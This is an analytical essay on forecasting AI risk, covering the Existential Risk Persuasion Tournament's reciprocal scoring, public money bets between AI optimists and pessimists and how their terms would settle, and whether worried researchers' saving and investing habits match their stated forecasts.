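The Forecasting Research Institute applied reciprocal scoring to AI risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. In four stages, they made forecasts, explained them, discussed them in teams and revised them. The Institute planned to score forecasts for years up to 2030 against the outcomes, and used reciprocal scoring for later years. It also offered money for arguments that made other people's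 forecasts more accurate.

Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, the reciprocal score depended on those predictions. Someone could forecast a 40% chance of extinction, predict that the experts' median would be 3%, and lose no points for disagreeing with them. This removed the pressure to hide an unusual view, but the score also gave participants no direct reason to report their own views honestly.

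The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives the medians for risks from AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
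| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups were closer on the risk from all causes. For extinction by 2100, the experts gave a median of 6% and the superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Despite their low figures for AI, the superforecasters as well as the experts gave it the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks.

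In their published account of the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that the discussions changed so few minds because participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more when no outcome was likely to embarrass them soon. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

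Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early question and had forgotten most of it by the time anyone replied. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the later study of cruxes replaced much of this process with video calls about a single subject, and the gap barely narrowed, so tedium can't explain most of the gap.

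The forecasters who did best on reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of each group, the median forecast for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. If the ability to predict other people's forecasts is a sign of good judgment, this supports the lower estimates.

Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and no better at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know one another's views. The top fifth also included only five AI experts.

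A scoring rule based on squared distance could produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose two experts each predict that the median expert estimate will match their own. One's estimate is 20%, the other's is 0.1%, and the true median is 3%. The pessimist is off by 17 percentage points and the optimist by 2.9, so the pessimist's penalty is more than thirty times as large, although both made the same mistake of assuming that others agreed with them.

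### The questions that came due by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

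The experts did better than the superforecasters on some subjects and worse on others. Three of the questions on AI asked how language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and another asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave a 24.6% chance to what happened and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold medal in 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. But the experts were further off on climate technology. They expected industrial plants to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

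If the four AI results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they are closer to a single event, since all four happened because AI improved faster than people expected. The ratio of the two groups' averages, about 2.5, is a more cautious estimate. With that ratio, an observer who had trusted both groups equally would put about 72% on the experts' view of AI progress.

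Better forecasts of AI progress don't show that the experts are right about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do.

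The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their forecasts of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting the best reciprocal scorers, who were less worried than the rest. If they were less worried because they were better forecasters, the people who were most accurate about real events should have been less worried too. But 38 questions is a small sample, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from cautious ones.

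The next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### When everyone is wrong together

The Olympiad question shows what can go wrong when forecasters are paid for agreeing. The superforecasters' median for a gold medal in 2025 was 2.3%. Under the scoring rule in the first example, a superforecaster who predicted 2% would have collected almost the full $100, and one who predicted 50% would have got nothing. Once the medal was won, the Brier score would have penalized the 2% forecast by 0.96 and the 50% forecast by 0.25.

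The way a question is asked can also lead groups to share a mistake. In a survey the Institute ran alongside the tournament, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute said the size of the effect had surprised the staff, but expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring would not reveal a distortion like this, because both teams answer the same question in the same form.

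On ordinary subjects, scoring people on how well they predict the crowd may still be a good way to find skilled forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that it identifies them almost as well as scoring against outcomes does. This works because crowds are fairly accurate on such subjects. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scoring against outcomes, and think it would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only for the next one to five years.

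The tournament paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. A pessimist could collect such a bonus years before any catastrophe. But a pessimist with a p(doom) of 50% would earn the bonus for accurate predictions by predicting that most experts would say 3%, which an optimist could do just as well. Reciprocal scoring doesn't reward people for an unpopular forecast that turns out to be right, as a bet does, so it can't replace the bets that Caplan and Cowen ask pessimists to make.

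## The record of bets between AI optimists and pessimists

Since 2022, economists, bloggers and AI researchers have bet money on public forecasts about AI. The table lists the main bets, except the three advance-payment bets on extinction and the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. The name and stake of the side that expected less change come first. Each stake is the amount its side pays if it loses.

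| Parties | Made | Stakes | Event | Deadline | Judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu v two readers of LessWrong | April 2022 | Up to $1,000 v up to $3,000 | At least two of seven AI milestones | Start of 2026 or of 2030 | Written criteria | Barnett conceded in March 2023, Besiroglu in December 2023 |
| Bryan Caplan v Barnett | January 2023 | $500 v $500 | An AI gets an A on five of Caplan's six latest exams | 30 January 2029 | Caplan, with appeal to Alex Tabarrok | Caplan expected to lose but did not concede in March 2023 |
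| Caplan v Barnett | July 2023 | $2,000 v $500, in shares | World output beats its previous peak by over 30% in one year | 1 January 2043 | None named | Open |
| Gary Marcus v Miles Brundage | December 2024 | $2,000 v $20,000, to charity | AI can do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | A panel | Open |
| Caplan v Holden Karnofsky | Around the start of 2025 | $5,000 v $1,000 | World output quadruples or halves | End of 2044 | Caplan | Open |
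| A trader called Marcus v Remmelt | Spring 2025 | $25,000 v $5,000 | The AI market crashes | End of 2026 | Company revenue figures | Open; Remmelt expects to lose |
| Vasco Grilo v David Manheim | May 2025 | $2,000 v $1,000 | US unemployment averages over 8% in 2027 | End of 2027 | Official statistics | Open |
| Freddie deBoer v Scott Alexander | February 2026 | $5,000 offered | Any of 17 economic measures leaves a set range | 14 February 2029 | Official statistics | Not agreed |
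| Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho v William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen | August 2026 | $240,000 v $60,000 | US output per person beats its previous peak by 15% within a year | End of 2033 | Official statistics, then an arbiter | Open |

### Exams and benchmarks

ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics exam in late 2022. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he expected AI to do the same. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed. They agreed that by 30 January 2029 an AI of Barnett's choice would sit Caplan's six most recent exams, and that Caplan would mark its answers as if a student had written them.

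GPT-4 came out about two months later, and a reader gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, despite getting the true-or-false verdict wrong on two of the six questions in the first part. That would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class, and Caplan gave an A to anything above 59. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said he had expected a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that his blog post had leaked the answers into the training data, but GPT-4 also got an A on a new exam (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

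The payment terms would be bad for anyone who feared an AI catastrophe. Barnett, who expected fast progress, paid his $500 at the start. If death or incapacity prevents either man from carrying out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the money. So if an AI could pass all six exams in 2027 but killed Barnett in 2028, before the test took place, Caplan's family would keep the $500.

Barnett had already taken the opposite side in another bet. In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong, a forum where many AI pessimists post, put the chance at over 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this strongly overstated. They listed seven milestones:

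- more than 80% on every subject in a broad test of knowledge;
- more than 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems;
- more than 80% on a set of hard programming problems;
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad;
- a single training run using hardware worth $1 billion, or an equally enormous amount of computation;
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away;
- a self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

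They would win if no more than one of these had happened by the deadline. They offered even odds with a deadline at the start of 2026, or 3:1 odds in their favour with a deadline at the start of 2030. One reader took half of the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500.

At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu only had to think slow progress was more than 25% likely, while the reader who took the bet had to think two milestones were at least 75% likely. Another reader objected that the bet didn't contradict the original claim, since someone who puts the chance of imminent danger at 30% can consistently turn down a bet that requires 75% confidence on a related question. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their milestones would be trivial for a dangerous AI, so anyone who believed the original claim should think them much more likely than 30%.

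The original writer was not convinced that all seven milestones were easier than taking over the world. A dangerous AI might need to write excellent software but have no use for driving or handling plates. Another commenter said an AI might rule every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. Three years after the bet, a reader noted that AI had reached all the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but that the dishwashing robot and the self-driving Tesla had not yet arrived.

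Barnett conceded in March 2023, nearly seven years before the later deadline. He didn't think he had lost yet, because GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on the knowledge test but the milestone required more than 80% on each of its 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought he almost certainly would lose, and that winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting. Besiroglu conceded that December. One of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research, and reserved the right to pay it back if the world turned out better than expected. So a pessimist collected the money, and could use it, long before the danger he was worried about.

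In a third bet on capabilities, made in June 2022, Scott Alexander predicted that within three years an AI would correctly draw complicated scenes from written descriptions. He claimed victory after three months, but an independent evaluation found that the pictures weren't good enough. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander 2025) reports that newer systems failed again in January 2024 and that ChatGPT succeeded in June 2025, the last month of the bet, so an opponent who had accepted his 2022 claim would have paid nearly three years early.

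### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus has offered much larger bets than any in the table. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his AI forecasts. When Musk later predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet against that too. The investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus describes both offers in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

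Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is for far less. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, in which they set out the terms, lists ten tasks. Some are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film. The hardest are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

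Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, he would lose about $16,000 on average in an ordinary bet. But both men also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity. That makes the bet a much weaker test of sincerity than an ordinary bet at the same odds, because Brundage will give away $20,000 even if he is right.

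Brundage and Marcus also don't clearly disagree about danger. Brundage thinks very rapid progress is the default and that somebody should put "brakes" on it. Marcus worries about rapid progress without similar progress in making AI systems share human values. If AI completes eight of the tasks in their bet, both would have more reason to worry.

The terms don't mention a catastrophe. The judges may take months to decide, so a disaster in early 2028 could stop them from settling the bet even if AI had already achieved the result. Neither man stands to profit, so an unsettled bet would hardly affect their finances.

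### Growth, shrinkage and deaths

In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan gave Barnett 4:1 odds against world output beating its previous peak by more than 30% in a single year before 2043. Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500. Both stakes are tied to the S&P 500 share index from its level on 27 July 2023, because Caplan realised that $2,000 would be a trivial sum by then if Barnett was right.

Using shares also changes the odds. If the index would rise fourfold by 2043 without explosive growth and tenfold with it, Barnett stands to lose $2,000 or win $20,000, so his break-even probability is about 9% instead of 20%. In September 2025 the forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave explosive growth a 15% chance. At that probability, Barnett would lose money on average at 4:1 and make money at 10:1. The bet is off if either man dies before it is settled, even of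 old age, so it can't pay out after extinction.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the only one in the table that clearly pays out whether the economy booms or collapses. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy enormously, but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays Caplan $1,000.

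Output must grow by about 7% a year to quadruple in twenty years. At 3% a year, it would grow by only about 80%. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet over every earlier twenty-year period. He breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, assuming he can collect whenever he wins.

He probably can't. If either man dies before the result is clear, nobody pays, though a backup judge still names a winner. Suppose a disaster that halved world output also killed half of all people at random. Caplan and Karnofsky would both survive only one time in four. Take a pessimist in Karnofsky's position who gives a 10% chance to the feast and a 10% chance to the famine. With payment certain, the pessimist would expect to gain $200:

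0.2 × $5,000 − 0.8 × $1,000 = $200.

If the famine pays only one time in four, and nobody owes anything the other three times, the pessimist expects to lose $175:

(0.1 + 0.025) × $5,000 − 0.8 × $1,000 = −$175.

So the bet suits someone who expects AI to bring abundance. The more of a person's fear is about catastrophe, the worse the terms are for them.

The feast doesn't have to be good for people, either. Caplan agreed to count production that official figures miss, and Karnofsky's example was a misaligned AI building huge amounts of things in outer space for its own purposes. AI doesn't have to cause the famine, so one caused by a nuclear war between governments would also count. Someone who knew only that Karnofsky had won would know that something extreme had happened, but not whether AI was dangerous.

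The growth bet of August 2026, the largest in the table, covers only booms. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) credits the economist Moll with putting it together. He proposed it on X on 14 August, and the two sides had agreed on the terms by the next day. It consists of three bets: MacAskill's $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie's and Cohen's $25,000 each against $100,000 from Ho.

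*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes an "honor commitment backed by reputation", and nobody has put any money aside. That may be why the bet could be so large, while Colbourn's much smaller ones stalled over guarantees. Unlike an optimist who pays Colbourn in advance, Ho pays nothing unless he loses.

To exclude growth unrelated to AI, the bet requires output per person to exceed its highest level up to a year earlier, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems. The fast-growth side wins as soon as the government publishes a qualifying figure, and MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. If a boom came in 2029 and a catastrophe in 2031, the charity would have perhaps two years to use the money.

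Moll's side would normally win if a catastrophe came without an earlier boom, since they win on any outcome other than fast growth. But a very deadly catastrophe could make them lose, because the bet measures output per person. Suppose an engineered pandemic killed 20% of Americans within a year, but automated factories and offices limited the fall in total output to 5%. Output per person would rise by nearly 19%, and MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen would win if they were still alive. The clause that excludes recession rebounds wouldn't help Moll, because output per person would never have fallen.

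### deBoer's seventeen thresholds

Freddie deBoer, a writer who thinks predictions about AI are wildly exaggerated, challenged Scott Alexander to a bet on whether the economy would stay normal. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer explained that he chose Alexander because he had put his name to *AI 2027* and takes a great interest in prediction markets. The stake was $5,000, according to a passage that a reader copied to Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. deBoer chose economic figures because people can measure them, whereas they can argue forever about whether something is artificial general intelligence.

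For deBoer to win, all 17 of his conditions must hold on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them all. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%. Real GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026, and the S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above. Other conditions limit inflation, inequality, profits, wages and the loss of white-collar jobs.

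Many readers thought these ranges were absurdly wide. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years, over three times its usual rate, without violating the GDP condition. A trader on Manifold argued that deBoer's point was weak if he needed ranges this wide to prove that nothing much would happen.

deBoer explained himself in a comment under *AI and the Economy*, by the economist Arnold Kling. He had found it "genuinely difficult" to set thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't trip. Only five years or so earlier, Covid had pushed US unemployment to about 15%. If he had set his limit at 12%, another pandemic could have cost him $5,000 without any help from AI. At 18% he was safe from a repeat of Covid, but AI could put several million more people out of work before he lost.

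Checking on a single date gives him some protection, since a shock in 2027 might have passed by 2029. It doesn't help with conditions that cover the whole period, such as the one on productivity, which fails if output per hour grows by more than 8% in any year or 20% over all three years. That condition is also much stricter than the one on GDP. For GDP to grow by 35% while output per hour grew by only 20%, Americans would have to work 12.5% more hours.

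The number of conditions is another problem, because deBoer loses if any one of them fails. The riskiest requires that no "occupational category" in the official statistics lose half its jobs. If this means narrow occupations, there are hundreds. Suppose there are 800, and each has a one in a thousand chance of halving within three years for some reason of its own. The chance that at least one does is 55%. With 22 broad groups instead, it is about 2%. Kling thought deBoer was rash to include this condition, and a reader in *zeshen's Shortform* on LessWrong would have taken deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

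Manifold's traders also thought the conditions on occupations and productivity were the most likely to fail. On a separate page, *Will the US economy still be normal*, they gave the first a 71% chance of holding and the second 78%. If these were independent, deBoer would have a 55% chance of meeting both. But on 23 February 2026 traders gave him a 61% chance of meeting all 17 conditions, so they seem to have expected the conditions to hold or fail together. Kling also gave him about 60%, but disagreed with his view of AI and thought many or all of his limits would break within six or eight years.

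Alexander didn't accept deBoer's three-year bet and wanted ten years instead. They still hadn't agreed on terms when deBoer discussed the bet in an interview on 18 February 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). If they had signed the three-year version, a collapse that cut GDP by a third would have paid Alexander, provided both men were alive and someone was still publishing the statistics.

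### A crash and a recession

Two bets from 2025 concern things going wrong in the near future, and in both the bettors ran into deBoer's difficulty.

The first bet is about AI companies failing. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet Marcus (a trader, not Gary Marcus) $5,000 against $25,000 that there would be a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt wanted to measure investment, because he expected investors to get scared while customers mostly kept paying. Marcus didn't want to lose because of interest rates, tariffs or a fall in the whole market, so they compromised on revenue. They count it as a crash if two of three things happen: OpenAI's yearly revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter.

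The compromise protected Marcus from events unrelated to AI, but it also meant that Remmelt could lose even if the crash he thought most plausible happened. Remmelt first put his chance of winning at one in four, then lowered it to one in eight. At that estimate his expected loss was $1,250, but he kept to the bet. He had planned to spend any winnings on organising communities to resist the weakened companies.

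Under the announcement of that bet, Vasco Grilo, who had bet against extinction with Colbourn, offered to bet against high unemployment. David Manheim, a superforecaster, accepted at smaller stakes. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) gives the terms. Grilo will pay Manheim $2,000 if US unemployment averages more than 8% over 2027, and will otherwise receive $1,000. The rate was 4% in 2024.

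This is the only agreed bet in the table that pays solely on a harm to ordinary people, but AI need not cause the harm. Manheim took his side partly because he expected AI to advance quickly and partly because he was pessimistic about American economic policy. Average unemployment in 2020, the first year of Covid, was officially 8.1%, which would have won him the bet. He thought the odds were close to fair and made the bet mainly to put his views on record. He also considered it a useful hedge, because money would be worth more to him if he turned out to be right. Other forum users objected that bets at near-fair odds show less than bets in which both sides expect a large profit.

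Either man could collect on the bet in nearly any recession, but they still discussed what to do if the government stopped publishing reliable figures. Manheim expected that they would choose an arbiter or call the bet off.

### How the losers responded

Barnett changed his mind in stages. In mid-2022 an AI did far better on the mathematics problems than he had expected, and he lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He said this mostly showed that the problems were easier than he had thought, as he had relied on descriptions and had only just looked at the problems himself. His median date for human-level AI became only a few years earlier.

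Before he conceded, he had written that the bet was a bad one even for someone who expected slow progress. A commenter on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* wrote that the pair lost because the commenter's timelines had been too long and because they hadn't noticed they would lose if past trends merely continued. Only the first is a mistake about the future of AI, since a forecaster with the same timelines who had studied the trends could have chosen harder milestones, and the bet might still be open.

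Barnett's views eventually changed a lot. In a later discussion with his colleague Ege Erdil, he expected AI to push US growth above 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. The lost bet can't fully explain the change, since AI had kept improving in the meantime.

Caplan had a longer record, and Barnett credits him with 24 wins in a row in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me" but wouldn't concede the bet, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck and because inflation was reducing what he would owe. A reader commenting on his Bet On It post asked whether the surprise would also change his view of AI safety. Three years later, when Caplan announced his bet with Colbourn, he still scoffed at the idea that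 AI could cause extinction.

This isn't necessarily stubborn, because the exam bet could have changed Caplan's mind a great deal about AI without changing any decision he had to make about extinction. Suppose that in January 2023 he gave AI a 1% chance of becoming powerful enough by 2030 to threaten humanity, and a 1% chance of destroying it if it did. His p(doom) would have been one in 10,000. If GPT-4's exam results persuaded him to raise the first figure to 10%, his p(doom) would have risen to one in 1,000, and he would still be right to offer Colbourn a bet with a break-even probability of 46%.

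Christiano said in advance how far losing the Olympiad bet should change his view of takeoff speed, but neither Barnett nor Caplan did the same for their views of the danger. So when they lost, or expected to, nobody could hold them to changing their minds about more than the subject of the bet.

### How few of the bets concern harm

Three of the nine rows in the table are about what AI can do, and two are about fast growth. Karnofsky's bet and deBoer's offer would pay out after either a boom or a collapse. Remmelt's bet pays if AI companies fail, which would probably make an AI catastrophe less likely. Only Manheim's is purely about a harm, and a recession could settle it.

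Most of these bets settle on AI capability or growth, and they happened because one side doubted that AI would become powerful soon. If optimists and pessimists had both expected rapid advances, they couldn't have found odds to bet at. The two sides are therefore people who expect fast progress and people who don't. The first group includes Karnofsky, who hasn't decided whether the changes will be good. An optimist who expects AI to be brilliant and harmless would side with MacAskill on growth and with Caplan on extinction.

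Benchmark results are at least some evidence about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected it before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But Epoch AI notes that someone can expect a long wait without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, as Barnett did in 2022 when he wrote that doing well on a handful of tests was a long way from reshaping the economy. People who agree on timing can also disagree about the danger.

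None of the nine bets pays out on a cyberattack, deaths caused by AI or an AI system escaping its makers' control. The three advance-payment bets are on extinction. That leaves out disasters short of extinction, on which optimists and pessimists seem to disagree enough to bet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of cruxes, the median pessimist thought a large AI disaster by 2030 nearly six times as likely as the median optimist did.

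Bettors may avoid this middle ground because the terms are hard to write. Manheim and deBoer chose official statistics, which settle a bet without an argument about causes but can't separate the effects of AI from those of a pandemic or a bad government. A bet on AI-caused deaths would need a panel to decide the cause, as the Institute proposed for its own questions, and two people betting $1,000 are unlikely to convene one.

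A harm bet would also have suited Colbourn less, because he wanted money that PauseAI could spend in 2024, and a bet on a disaster pays only after the disaster.

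## What refusing to bet shows

AI pessimists have made very few bets on catastrophe, and Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan think this shows that the pessimists doubt their own predictions. In his August post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that few if any of the worriers buy puts, perhaps because deep down they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all". Caplan makes the same argument about debt. When he announced his bet with Greg Colbourn, he said that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that people who took the view seriously obviously would.

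They argue that a sincere pessimist would gain by betting, buying put options or borrowing, and that people usually do what they expect to gain from. They conclude that few pessimists are sincere, because hardly any do these things.

How much a refusal shows depends on what share of sincere pessimists would have bet. Suppose an observer thinks a pessimist is equally likely to be sincere or exaggerating, and that nobody who exaggerates would bet. If half of the sincere ones would bet, a refusal lowers the chance that the pessimist is sincere from 50% to 33%. If only one in twenty would bet, a refusal lowers that chance to 49%.

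People have other reasons to doubt the forecasts. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some forecasters the warnings might partly be a marketing strategy. Others may be sincere but not want to stake money on their estimates because, like Geoffrey Hinton, they regard them as wild guesses.

### How much a pessimist should save

Caplan's test is about borrowing, which is an extreme way of not saving. Suppose someone has a fixed sum to divide between now and retirement, and would split it evenly if they were sure of living that long. Let s be the chance that humanity survives until then. In a standard economic model, the share they should save is

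k / (1 + k), where k = s^(1/c).

The number c measures how much the person minds being poor. If c is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to them when they have half as much to spend. If c is 3, it is worth eight times as much.

| Chance that humanity survives until retirement | Share saved if c is 1 | Share saved if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
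| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should save almost as much as an optimist, a difference too small for their friends to notice. Even someone who puts it at 50% should save a substantial amount. It makes sense to behave as Caplan expects only if you are nearly certain of extinction, and most pessimists are less certain than that.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a simpler rule, which is to save X% as much as you otherwise would if you think there is an X% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by the time you retire. At 50%, this halves your savings, while the model cuts them by a third at most. The rule cuts more because it also leaves out the futures in which AI arrives and people survive. Savings might be useless in those futures if everyone is rich,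 or very valuable if nobody can earn a wage.

### What worried researchers do with their money

In November 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how their forecasts affect their finances. The table combines their answers as reported in Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement* and in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη* (2026).

| Expert | Forecast | What they do |
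|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction over the next century, unless humanity changes course | Pays as much as he can into his pension; avoids investing directly in leading AI labs |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly 2 to 20 years from now | Plans for retirement much as he would anyway |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning; has turned down large sums from industry |
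| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has paid nothing into his pension for about ten years |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before and owns AI shares |
| Andreas Kirsch | A disaster on the scale of Covid quite likely within five years without precautions | Has not changed his conservative investments |

The two who have stopped planning for retirement, Krueger and Soares, both expect the danger within about ten years. Yampolskiy's probability is much higher, but it covers a century. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and he would have a 25% chance of reaching a retirement twenty years away. In the model above, he should then save between 20% and 39% of his money. He gives a similar explanation himself, saying he would rather not be poor if humanity survives.

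Gleave expects superintelligent AI to destroy jobs, so he wants savings to replace his wages. About half of his portfolio is in global index funds, and the rest includes shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and two makers of memory chips. If AI disappoints, he will lose money on those shares but still have many years of wages. A pessimist like Gleave therefore invests much as an AI optimist would. Yglesias thinks critics are partly responsible for their own confusion, because they call everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why these people don't act as if the world is doomed.

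Some researchers act that way. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. He has a good deal of money, mostly from company shares, and plans to have less every year. He told Business Insider that he knew many other AI researchers doing the same, according to 虎嗅's Chinese translation of the article, *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). Running down your savings has the same effect as an advance payment from an optimist, but you don't need to find a lender or persuade anyone to trust you.

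Stopping pension payments is weak evidence of pessimism, though, because people do it for other reasons. Soares stopped when he left Google, and many people pay less into a pension after changing jobs. Elon Musk tells people not to worry about retirement savings because he expects AI to make everyone rich, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, stopped because he couldn't imagine his money sitting in an account until he was 60 in a world that will have changed so much, which could mean a utopia or a disaster. According to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, stayed out of his employer's pension plan in 2023 because he wanted money he could reach in a catastrophe, so he was preparing for a disaster rather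 than spending everything before it.

Giving up pay is stronger evidence. Yglesias says he ignored a tip that would have paid off, which was to get a job at Anthropic and enjoy the shares. Jacob Coxon had such a job and left before his shares had vested, or become fully his, NDTV reported in September. A researcher given the name Henry in the Business Insider article donates a third of his income to AI safety charities, and puts the chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years at about 50%. Coxon and Henry have probably given up far more than the $5,000 or $10,000 a year that Cowen wants people like them to spend on puts. Their sacrifices show that they care a lot about the danger, but not how likely they think it is. Coxon might have left over a 2% risk if he thought it wrong to impose that on people who hadn't agreed to it.

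### People who feared nuclear war

Pessimists sometimes answer Cowen by asking whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites for continuing to pay their mortgages. Some did change their plans. Daniel Ellsberg, who lived to 92, worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the Pentagon. According to Bunk, he didn't pay into its "extremely generous" retirement plan because he doubted that he and his colleagues would save the world.

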